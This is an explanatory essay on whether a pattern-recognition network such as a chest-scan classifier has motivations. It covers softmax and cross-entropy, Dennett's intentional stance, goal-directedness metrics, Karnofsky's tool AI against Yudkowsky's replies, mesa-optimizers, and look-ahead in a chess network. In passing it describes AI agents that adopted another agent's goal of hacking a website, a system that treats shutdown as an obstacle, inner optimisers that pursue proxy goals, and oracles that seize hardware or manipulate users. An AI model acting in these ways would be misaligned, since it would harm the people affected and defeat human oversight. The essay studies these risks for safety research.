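# Whether a pattern-recognition network needs motivations, and how a pure classifier can add to AI risk

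## What a pattern-recognition network does, and what a motivation would be

Pattern recognition means sorting inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or patches of skin into benign or malignant. A classifier is software that does this using a trained function, which takes an input and returns a score for each label in a fixed set. The function is now usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical settings are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer.

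A network that labels chest X-rays takes in a scan and outputs three numbers, one each for "clear", "pneumonia" and "tumour". People who study the risks of AI disagree about what such a network could add to those risks. Some hold that it is safe because it wants nothing. Others reply that recognition at a high enough level would require goals, or that a network can do harm without having any. The network can clearly do harm if it misses a tumour and a doctor who trusts it sends the patient home. It is harder to say whether the network could want anything, and the answer depends on what it computes and on what "want" means.

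### From pixels to probabilities

The X-ray enters the network as a grid of brightness values, 250,000 of them if the image is 500 pixels square. The first layer multiplies these values by weights, adds up the products in many combinations, and applies a non-linear rule to each sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on, often through dozens of layers. Without the non-linear rule, the whole stack would reduce to a single layer of weighted sums. The weights, and the constants that each layer adds to its sums, are the network's parameters.

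The last layer produces one raw score per label. Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total:

probability of a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

For one scan the numbers might run like this:

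| Label | Raw score | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.705 |
| Pneumonia | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.259 |
| Tumour | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.035 |

The third column adds up to 10.475, and dividing each of its entries by that total gives the last column. This division is the network's last step. A probability of 0.035 for a tumour may be a reason to do nothing or to order a second scan, and a decision rule outside the network determines which.

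### How training sets the parameters

Before training, the network's parameters are random and its probabilities are useless. Training requires scans that radiologists have already labelled and a measure of how badly the network does on each one. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the scan in the table does show pneumonia, the loss is −ln 0.259, or 1.35. The loss would have been 0.11 if the network had given pneumonia a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it had given 0.01, so confident errors produce the largest losses.

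Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program uses calculus to find how fast the loss would change as each parameter changes, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The arithmetic is simplest for the raw scores, where this rate of change, or slope, is the label's probability if the label is wrong and the probability minus one if it is correct. In this example, the slopes are 0.705 for clear, −0.741 for pneumonia and 0.035 for tumour. Subtracting them from the raw scores would give 1.29, 1.74 and −1.04, raising the probability of pneumonia from 0.259 to 0.587 and reducing the loss from 1.35 to 0.53. A real training program works back through the layers from these slopes to adjust the parameters, not the raw scores. It takes much smaller steps and repeats the procedure many times over all the scans.

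Once training ends, the parameters no longer change, so the same scan yields the same three numbers regardless of what has happened to patients since. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, counts many systems that map inputs to outputs among those with no memory, which work as if someone reset them before each new input. It also describes a diagnosis assistant that gets no direct feedback once it is in use, though some can still reach it through the kinds of cases that doctors bring and how often they bring them. Some other products, such as personal assistants, keep learning from their users, but the scan classifier here does not.

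### Three things people call a goal

Saying that the network's goal is to label scans correctly can mean at least three things, and arguments about AI risk often shift from one meaning to another.

It may refer to the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the parameters to improve. For the scan classifier, this is low average cross-entropy on the labelled scans. The loss formula is part of the training program, and the finished network does not compute a loss when it processes a new scan. It would work just as well if the hospital deleted the training program. Whether training can leave behind an inner optimiser, a search inside the network with its own criterion, is a separate question. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly insist on separating the internal goal a system should have from the external measure of its performance and from what people ultimately want. In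 their maze example, the system's goal may be to get out quickly, while a competition scores it on how few squares it revisits and a supervisor gives hints about the shortest route. These criteria may be more or less compatible.

The sentence may instead describe a goal that an observer ascribes because doing so predicts behaviour. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this idea its standard form. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view that an observer can take any of three stances towards a system. From the physical stance, the observer predicts a thermostat's behaviour from the way its metal strip bends as it cools. From the design stance, the observer needs to know only that the device closes a switch when the room is colder than the dial setting. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thermostat as rational, credits it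 with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what would satisfy them. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett gives the resulting explanation, which is that the thermostat perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise the temperature. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a passage in which Dennett sets aside whether the object "really" has beliefs and intentions and considers only whether the stance predicts its behaviour efficiently.

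In the strongest sense, a motivation is a preference over outcomes, held inside the system, that makes it choose its outputs for their effects. Such a system needs to estimate what each available output would bring about and rank those results to decide which output to give. Dennett's essay *True Believers* (1981) compares two views of belief. On one view, whether a person has a particular belief is an objective internal fact about which outsiders can make good guesses, like whether the person has a particular virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, like whether the person has style or talent. A goal ascribed to a system can also be a matter of interpretation, but a preference that selects outputs has to exist inside the system. From here on, "motivation" means this internal preference.

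The three meanings come apart as soon as one applies them to actual devices.

| System | Training objective | Goal an observer might ascribe | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None; a designer chose the mechanism | Keep the room at 20°C | No |
| Scan classifier | Low cross-entropy on labelled scans | Get the diagnosis right | None visible in the computation |
| Route planner | None in the classic form; a programmer wrote the criterion | Get the driver there quickly | Borderline |
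| Next-word predictor | Low cross-entropy on text | Continue the text plausibly | None visible in a single prediction |

Ascribing a goal to a thermostat can lead to wrong predictions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. A drop in temperature would then turn on the air conditioner, which would cool the room further. "It wants 20 degrees" is therefore a good prediction only while the thermostat's surroundings stay the same. Bennett points to a different shortcoming, which is that the goal adds nothing to a description of the switch, because a thermostat has only one behaviour. An animal, by contrast, seeks food in many ways in response to many sensory inputs, and the word "seeks" captures what those behaviours have in common, which a purely mechanical description would miss.

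The scan classifier passes the numbers through its layers once and never compares what would follow from a high score for "tumour" with what would follow from a low one. A route planner is a borderline case. It estimates the travel times of many candidate routes and returns the quickest, so predicted results determine its output. But these are the results of driving the route. The planner does not estimate how the driver will react to the display, or choose what to show in order to produce a reaction.

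A next-word predictor resembles the scan classifier more than its fluent output suggests. A base language model, as Levine describes it, takes a portion of text and returns a probability distribution over the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training minimises the model's average surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is the same loss used for the scan classifier, with a vocabulary in place of the three diagnoses. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes the same point, that language models "as such" output distributions, and separate machinery samples from these to make coherent text. The resemblance to the classifier is much weaker when the predictor runs in a loop, with its words fed back in and allowed to trigger actions. Levine thinks the old objection that software has no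 goals is right for calculators and compilers, but he finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents. He cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of these agents adopted a goal, supplied by another AI agent, of hacking the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

Several groups have tried to replace intuition about such cases with a test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses causal experiments, and defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for turning what it observes into what it does) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice on the floor sends the mouse the wrong way a quarter of the time, so going right wins the cheese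 70 per cent of the time. If the experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left and the mouse learns of the change, it starts going left. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

By this test, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it does not respond when someone turns the heater into a cooler. A policy produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward) is generally not an agent either, because it is frozen after training. Kenton and colleagues add that both would count as agents if one included the process that made them. A designer who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, and retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy.

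The same reasoning applies to the scan classifier. Suppose the hospital began treating the patients marked "clear" and sending home those marked "pneumonia". The classifier would keep returning the same numbers, so it is not an agent on its own. Retraining it on the same labelled scans would not correct the problem, because the loss does not depend on what the hospital does with the labels. Changing the labels or the loss formula would affect the result of retraining. The staff would presumably notice the problem, and the network and staff together would pass the test, but the adaptation would come from the staff.

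MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's practical criterion into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They pick a candidate utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. For each level of success a system could reach on it, they construct the most random policy that reaches that level. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and score how much better it predicts than uniform guessing. In a simplified version of the mouse example with no ice, a mouse that moves at random scores zero, and one that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, which is the natural logarithm of 2 and the maximum for a choice between two moves.

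The framework also covers classification, and a fixed classifier's score depends heavily on the outcome chosen. If the outcome is "the label matches the diagnosis", a classifier that always gives the right one of three labels gets the maximum score, ln 3 or about 1.10. If the outcome is the patient's health and nobody reads the output, the score is zero, because a system has no goal-directedness towards something it cannot affect, as MacDermott and colleagues prove. Once the hospital begins to treat patients according to the labels, the score towards their health can rise above zero although no parameter has changed. The score therefore depends on the ascribed goal and does not measure a motivation. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy scores the maximum towards its own actions, which makes it pointless to measure a language model against the text it outputs,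 and that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right variable. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones.

Some critics doubt that any such measure can be objective. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, now or tomorrow, with olives or without. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Abel and colleagues observe that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. They also argue that whether a fixed policy is adaptive depends on what counts as adapting. It is adaptive if any response to a new input counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

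This last point applies to the scan classifier, which gives different scores for different scans by a fixed rule. When the subject is risk, though, there is good reason to prefer the stricter standard. An operator needs to know whether a system would work around a change in its circumstances to get the same result, and sensitivity to the input alone doesn't show that.

Behaviour is not conclusive either. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a picture of the world, and failure may come from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for ability by estimating what a model can do from its performance on subtasks, then measuring how far it uses those capabilities in a larger task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues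 (2026) also studied the network's internal activity. They had a language model navigate grid mazes one move at a time and trained probes, small functions that read this activity, to decode what the network represented. The probes recovered a coarse map showing the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with the map and the plans.

The behaviour alone would have been harder to interpret. When the maze contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. An observer could interpret this as a desire for keys or as a habit left over from training on text about keys and doors. Internal evidence like this is the right kind for a claim about motivation, but it comes from one model on one simple task, and Arghal and colleagues say there is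 no established method yet for attributing goals reliably.

### Oracle, tool and agent

Writers on AI safety use three further terms for whole systems. An oracle is a system confined to answering questions. Tool AI is Holden Karnofsky's term for a system that calculates and displays options but does not carry them out. An agent is a system that chooses its outputs for their predicted effects.

The scan classifier resembles a very narrow oracle that can be asked only one question and answers with one of three labels. The route planner is a typical tool. The thermostat acts on the world but is not an agent in this sense. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its working definition requires a component that generates courses of action from goals and observations. This excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps software on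 a cluster of servers in a specified state, because the operator's policy is fixed in advance.

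## Whether recognising patterns requires wanting anything

The best-known argument that competence requires goals appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People kept suggesting to him that a superintelligence could be an oracle, which would only answer questions and so would need no goals. He replied that it "needs goals in order to decide how to think".

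His argument has four steps:

1. Good answers are a narrow target. Almost any random arrangement of a computer's memory would produce nonsense.
2. Hitting a narrow target reliably takes optimisation, a process that favours some results over others. Yudkowsky measures its strength by how small a target it can hit in a large space of possibilities.
3. Optimisation needs a goal. An oracle's goal is to answer questions, which gives rise to subgoals such as acquiring information, choosing efficient ways to solve problems and improving its own code.
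4. A powerful optimiser that does not share human values is dangerous, even if answering questions is all it wants.

Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who tells a stranger that it is 7:30 relies on a highly optimised brain, a watch they bought, and the ability to turn their head, which they learned in infancy, but the reply doesn't seem to involve a goal.

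### Optimisation before and after training

Only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of answers are good ones for the scan classifier too. Suppose a hospital tests it on 1,000 scans, each with one correct label out of three. A program that guessed at random would get them all right about once in 10^477 attempts. Real classifiers make mistakes, but a good one is still far too accurate to be explained by chance, so something must have selected its parameters. That was gradient descent, which finished before the hospital installed the network.

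*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two game-playing programs. One uses minimax, looking ahead through possible moves and assuming the opponent will always make the best reply. The other looks up its move in a table. If the table contains the moves that minimax would choose, both programs play equally well, but only the first seems to be trying to win. The second relies on search that was done earlier, to fill the table. A classifier is more than a table, since it can label scans that nobody has seen before, but training likewise selects its way of labelling before it is used.

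The word "goal" becomes ambiguous in the third step. Yudkowsky allows readers to quibble about terminology if they accept that strong optimisation pressure has to exist somewhere. For the classifier, it exists in the training program, so it is a goal only in the sense of a training objective. Yudkowsky's own example shows that optimisation does not require a preference, since natural selection shaped humans for replication without wanting anything. Selection did produce creatures with drives of their own, so training might also leave a goal inside a network. But that would show only that training can produce a goal, not that recognition requires one.

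The subgoals on Yudkowsky's list do not arise when the classifier runs. Radiologists supplied its information, its layers process every scan in the same order, and it cannot edit its code. Its output is one of only three labels, so it does not have to search all possible responses for an answer.

A more capable system might have to choose its own line of thought, but directing a computation is different from directing events in the world. A chess program decides which variations to examine and drops the ones that look poor, and its criterion covers only positions on the board. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, discussed a case in which this difference might disappear. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute. Tallinn asked what an oracle would do with a very hard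 question, such as whether P equals NP, an unsolved problem about which computations can be done quickly. He assumed that the oracle would prefer a future in which the question had an answer. He had also warned that an oracle might turn the planet into computing hardware to produce or check an answer.

That danger follows from the preference Tallinn assumed. A program has a reason to acquire more computers if it ranks future states of the world by whether they contain an answer, but not if it compares candidate answers for a fixed amount of processing time and returns the best one. Both programs could fairly be said to "optimise for the answer", so we can't tell from that description whether a system is dangerous.

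A classifier's lack of preferences can also be a reason for concern. Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle would think about the consequences of its answers and care about them as its questioners do. The scan classifier does neither, so the hospital has to do both.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky's alternative began as a two-line program. The first line gives a prediction function some data and a hypothetical action, and the second prints the prediction. He developed the idea in a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The relevant part also appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012).

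Karnofsky's model for a tool was the route planner in Google Maps, whose users can reject the route it displays, change the settings and get another. He generalises this into two steps. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given an existing set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays the calculation, including the action's likely consequences and other options that scored well.

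Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise the parameter in the world, so Karnofsky calls it a "category error" to describe the tool as wanting something. He sees no reason to expect its display to deceive anyone, though it could still misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first. He also argues that the tool would not need to go out and gather information. It takes its data as fixed, and if more data would help, it can display a recommendation to collect some.

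Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky's 2008 argument was vague on the main point, because Yudkowsky did not explain why powerful optimisation could not run in tool mode when nearly all existing software can. The institute conceded in a reply that it had not yet addressed tool AI in clear argumentative writing.

Karnofsky limits his claim to programs in which a programmer can separate calculation from execution. The scan classifier easily meets that condition. It does not even perform the tool's first step, calculating which action would be best, so the word "wanting" fits it less well than it fits Google Maps.

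Tallinn doubted that tools have no goals. He suggested that an oracle might have an implicit goal of maximising the probability that its answer is true, and noted that almost every AI system contains a function that maximises something. This is correct, but a function can find the largest number in a list without preferring any state of the world. He also made the more practical objection that someone could write a short "master" program that calls the predictor repeatedly and acts on the results, for example by asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that his tool would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to take over the world. The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would outcompete tools anyway.

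### What Yudkowsky's reply adds

Karnofsky had sketched a program that would predict and rate the outcome of every possible action, then report the best action. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) called this a "planning Oracle" and argued that it would be much harder to build safely than its description suggested. No program could do this for general problems, because there are far too many possible actions. Even a route planner uses shortcuts, some of which find a route that is only close to the best.

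Anyone can check whether a series of moves solves a Rubik's Cube, but it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Yudkowsky concludes that a general planner's answers would depend on its search method as well as on what the user asked for. To do better than people on problems like this one, it would also have to do original research and write its own code.

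He identifies four components that Karnofsky's sketch leaves unexplained. Most of them are missing from a classifier, or much simpler.

| Component | Planning oracle | Scan classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the user wants | Works it out from a request | People chose the labels before training |
| Model of the world | Predicts the results of many kinds of action | Relates scans to labels |
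| Search | Finds a plan among too many to check | Computes all three scores |
| Explanation | Makes the plan and its effects clear to the user | None, unless someone adds it |

The explanation component causes the most trouble for Karnofsky's category error. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could justify a move only with billions of possible sequences, which no player could follow. A designer might therefore require a planning oracle to make its plans understandable. The program would then have to model the user and predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs. Choosing an explanation on that basis would make it an agent, because it would be selecting outputs for their effects on a person.

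In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a reader, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that death is certain and close. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. The program scores well because its prediction was accurate. Rewarding it only for good outcomes would create a different problem, since it might tell the patient something false that led to whatever it counted as good.

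This objection does not apply when programmers fix the format of the display in advance, as they do for a simple map, because nothing then selects the output for its effect on the reader. Karnofsky's argument holds for that kind of display, which includes the scan classifier's three numbers, but not for one that the program optimises against a model of its user.

Two other points in Yudkowsky's reply do apply to classifiers, although neither involves wanting. First, people may have to take the output on faith. A doctor who asks why the tumour score is 0.035 can be shown the network's arithmetic, but millions of weighted sums are no more useful as an explanation than Deep Blue's search tree. Second, most software acts without human approval. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders in microseconds, and a hospital could likewise let a score trigger a decision before anyone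 reads it.

### Whether a yes-or-no learner narrows the future

A debate on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, produced a narrower defence of classifiers. One participant claimed that every known learning algorithm has a utility function. His example was the support vector machine, which separates two classes of data points by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. He argued that the margin could count as its utility and the steps of the algorithm as its decisions.

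Another participant replied that a criterion for fitting a boundary is different from a procedure for planning actions. A learner that can only output "in the class" or "not in the class" does not optimise the world. In his words, "it does not narrow the future", meaning that the learner has no information that its outputs make some future states of the outside world more likely than others.

The words "to its own knowledge" are essential because a label can change a patient's future, and even a spinning hard drive physically affects its surroundings, as Yudkowsky points out in his discussion of boxed AI systems. The defence is that the classifier contains no estimate of these effects, so they cannot influence which label it gives. This supports the claim that the classifier has no motivation, but gives no reason to think that its labels are harmless.

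The defence also depends on what the learner can represent. The first participant answered that a system able to form any computable hypothesis could, with enough information, model itself, its operators and their reactions to its output. It would then have the knowledge that the yes-or-no learner lacks, even if its only output were a display for its programmers. But he did not show that it would use this knowledge to choose what to display. A system can predict that its answer will cause a panic and still give the answer it would have given otherwise.

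### The engineer's view and the biologist's view

Scott Alexander's *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (2016) contrasts two answers to the question of how large a change would turn a recogniser into something with motivations. The "Bostromian paradigm", named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the idea of AI systems as strategic agents that maximise programmed goals. Alexander, a blogger, wrote the post after neural networks had begun to match people at recognising speech and faces, and warned readers that it was uninformed speculation.

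From what he calls the engineer's perspective, recognition is one tool among many. An automated theorem-prover can assess new mathematics, but something else has to want theorems and use them. Similarly, an AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible might use a neural network to recognise them, while its desire for paperclips came from some other, still unknown component.

From a biologist's perspective, the whole brain runs on broadly similar cells. Alexander suggested that the frontal lobe, which people associate with planning and the will, probably evolved from areas that handled perception in fish. He also saw parallels between perception and choice, such as the way a grey figure looks white against a dark background and a mediocre option looks good beside worse ones. If perception and motivation run on similar machinery, researchers who have built one may need only small changes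 to build the other. Alexander expected the result to be closer to the human mixture of desires than to single-minded maximisation, and he hoped such a system could learn a moral sense from examples.

Recent neuroscience offers some support for the idea that perception and motivation are close, but much less for the idea that the alterations needed to produce motivation would be small. Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026) summarises a seminar by Amitai Shenhav, whose laboratory studies decisions based on value. One of its headings is "Affect as perception", with affect meaning feeling or emotion, which is a version of Alexander's idea. According to the summary, however, models from Shenhav's field work well on constrained laboratory tasks but do poorly on ordinary behaviour, such as driving while adjusting the radio and talking to a child. If researchers cannot yet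 model everyday motivation, nobody knows how few changes would produce it. A link between affect and perception would also not confirm Alexander's account of how the frontal lobe evolved.

The resemblance between the brain and neural networks is also weaker than Alexander's post suggests. One of his readers, a researcher in the field, pointed out that decision trees also have nodes in layers and sort things into hierarchies, yet nobody compares them to the sensory cortex. Others noted that image classifiers usually pass information in one direction, whereas even the visual cortex receives much feedback from other areas. Engineers do use networks with feedback connections for tasks that unfold over time.

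The biologist and the engineer can both be right about the scan classifier. Engineers can build an image classifier and a game-playing policy from the same kinds of layers and train both by gradient descent, so the biologist is right that the parts are similar. But the two systems differ in their training objectives and in whether their outputs lead to further inputs, so the engineer has good reason to treat recognition and motivation as separate functions. Similar parts make it easier to build a motivated system, but they do not give the recogniser a motivation.

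### Hard prediction and the planning of thoughts

AI alignment researchers have developed a more careful version of Yudkowsky's third step, starting from how people solve hard problems. Someone faced with a long mathematical question recognises roughly what type it is, picks a strategy, works on one part, looks at the result and decides what to think about next. This is a kind of planning, because the person chooses thoughts for their usefulness.

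Suppose a machine has to predict a person's answer to a problem. If the answer is likely to be correct, the machine may need to solve the problem itself, which means dividing it into useful parts. If it divides the problem badly, it will waste computing power and predict badly. To predict what someone would conclude after two weeks of research, the machine may have to choose what to compute at least as well as that person chooses what to think about.

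The argument is much weaker for quick judgements. One participant passed on a suggested cut-off, that a network can directly learn anything a person can do in about 100 milliseconds, which includes recognising a face but not writing a proof. This is a rule of thumb, but there is a plausible reason for it. Neurons take milliseconds to respond, so a tenth of a second leaves time for at most a few dozen steps in sequence, which is comparable to the number of layers in many networks.

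Some tasks fall in between. A weather predictor might need to decide which clouds to simulate in detail. Engineers could train a network to make that choice by rewarding it whenever an extra simulation improved the forecast. This is a primitive kind of planning, but it is judged only on the forecast's accuracy, so it doesn't require a preference about the weather.

Predicting people is riskier because people have goals. A predictor might work by inferring what someone is trying to achieve and then planning towards the same end. If it planned well but inferred the wrong goal, it could output a capable plan for the wrong objective. On this argument, a perfectly accurate predictor would be safe, but a partly accurate one might not be. Critics replied that a predictor need not have planning built in by hand, just as a weather model does not need a built-in faculty for weather. Defenders of the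 argument accepted that training might produce the planning instead, but thought this would be worse because nobody would understand how the planning worked.

A single-pass classifier can do little of this. It performs the same sequence of operations on every scan and cannot spend longer on a difficult one. Its limited depth does not rule out every form of planning, since Arghal and colleagues decoded plans several moves long from a language model's internal activity. But detecting a tumour does not require a classifier to reproduce anyone's plans, and radiologists can often see a tumour at a glance. A fixed network may do worse when a diagnosis takes prolonged reasoning about a patient's history.

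### Long tasks and obstacles

In 2023, AI systems were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or writing a series of novels with extensive foreshadowing, and they showed little sign of wanting anything. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that year that these were more or less the same fact, and he expected both to change together.

Soares argues that long projects keep running into unexpected obstacles. A system that drifted towards a new target after each one would rarely finish anything, so a successful system has to keep returning to the same target. He defines this persistence as wanting "in the behaviorist sense". Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

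Under this definition, the link between long tasks and wanting is close to a tautology, as Soares admits. His "wanting" is weaker than a motivation because he makes no claim about what happens inside the system. It still matters for risk, because a system that can get around any obstacle may treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. Soares adds that the system's target may differ from the one it was trained on.

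A system that persists within one task need not have a permanent goal. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Jeremy Gillen claims that high capability implies long-term goals that stay the same when the context changes. mattmacdermott finds parts of that argument shaky and distinguishes a system with one fixed goal from one that can pursue goals capably but takes them from its context. The agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 look more like the latter, since another agent supplied their goal.

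The scan classifier does not show even this weaker kind of wanting. Its task ends once it produces one set of scores, so it has no chance to notice a setback and try something else. If a clerk files the scores under the wrong patient's name, the classifier will not try to correct the mistake.

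## Whether training for prediction can produce a goal inside the network

Labelling scans does not require a goal, but a network could still acquire one in training. Gradient descent adjusts the network to lower the loss, regardless of how the network arrives at its answers. If an internal search for good outputs lowered the loss more than a collection of fixed rules did, training could build that search, and the search would need some criterion for what counts as good. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the standard analysis of this possibility, and it calls the result a "mesa-optimizer", or inner optimiser.

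### How training could build a search

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition depends on the system's structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap is therefore not an optimiser, and an image classifier generally isn't either, because the search happened earlier, when the cap was designed or the classifier was trained.

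Their argument that other networks might differ starts from the amount of selection needed to reach a given standard of performance. They measure selection in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can do all the selecting in advance by tuning the network's rules, or it can produce a network that does some of the selecting itself for each new input. Tuning the rules takes less effort if most inputs need similar treatment. But if every kind of input needs its own policy, training has to divide its effort among them all, while a network that searches for a policy itself can put its full effort into the input it receives.

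A simple formula expresses this trade-off:

selection per kind of input = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

P is the number of bits that training supplies, and N is the number of kinds of input that need different policies. The search contributes x bits each time it runs, and building it uses up f(x) of the training bits. Suppose that training supplies 1,000 bits and that building each bit of search uses up 10 of them. With five kinds of input, tuned rules provide 200 bits for each kind, while using all the training bits to build search would provide only 100. With 100 kinds, tuned rules provide 10 bits for each, and search still provides 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that it makes many questionable assumptions.

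They also argue that search is a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in a large maze is long, but a program that can solve any maze is fairly short. Training tends to favour simple functions, so it might produce the general program even if the network saw only one maze.

Other features of training make search less likely to develop. Search takes computation time, and a fixed number of layers limits how much a network has. Memory makes search easier because the network can store intermediate results. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may be no better than none, so training may never reach a complete one. These obstacles, along with the scan classifier's single narrow task, make it less likely to contain an inner optimiser. A network that predicts people is more likely to contain one. Hubinger and colleagues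 suggest that a system able to reason about human choices could reuse the same machinery to make its own.

### Why its criterion might be the wrong one

Training compares outputs, so it cannot distinguish between two internal criteria that lead to the same outputs. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a system learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A system that seeks doors and one that seeks red things do equally well. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, the second system will navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors. Training may even favour such a proxy, because detecting red is easier than working out what the training objective rewards.

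This example comes from reinforcement learning, where the network acts. The conclusion is less alarming for a network trained on labelled examples. A network that reads scans could in principle search through possible arrangements of tissue for the one that best explains the image. It would then be an inner optimiser, and it could give wrong diagnoses if its criterion for the best explanation were flawed. But it would be ranking explanations of the image, not possible futures for the patient, so it would still have no motivation in the sense used here.

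Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. They offered theory instead of examples because they expected inner optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

### What it would take to steer the world through answers

A network that steered events through its answers would have to meet three conditions:

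1. It represents the effects of its outputs, meaning that it contains information about what would follow if it gave one answer and not another.
2. It prefers some of those effects to others.
3. It has enough depth or memory to compare possible outputs and choose between them on that basis.

The scan classifier does not meet the first condition, as far as anyone can tell from its training. It was trained on pairs of scans and labels, with no record of what a hospital did after receiving a score, so it would have no information with which to act on a preference about biopsies.

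Chess networks and language predictors are harder cases, and researchers have looked inside both.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network takes in a board position, passes it once through 15 layers and returns a probability for every legal move. In form, the network is much like a classifier whose labels are moves. It also learned in a similar way, from examples of what an earlier model's search had preferred in each position, and nobody programmed it to look ahead.

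The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. A player who judged the knight move by its immediate result would see only the loss of a piece.

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network used information about White's second move when choosing the first. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, recorded the network's internal activity, and copied the activity for one square into a run on the original board. In layer 10, copying the activity for the square where the later move would land reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Even the most influential of the unrelated squares reduced the log odds by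 only 0.55 on average. A small probe also read the later move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random parameters.

These experiments show that the network looks ahead along one line of play, but not that it compares several lines, which would be closer to the search that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

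Later work gives a reason to doubt that the network has a goal of winning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the same network favoured after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had found the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead worked normally in these cases, but later layers favoured safer play, and the correct move usually involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from this preference for safety, it recovered the solution in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

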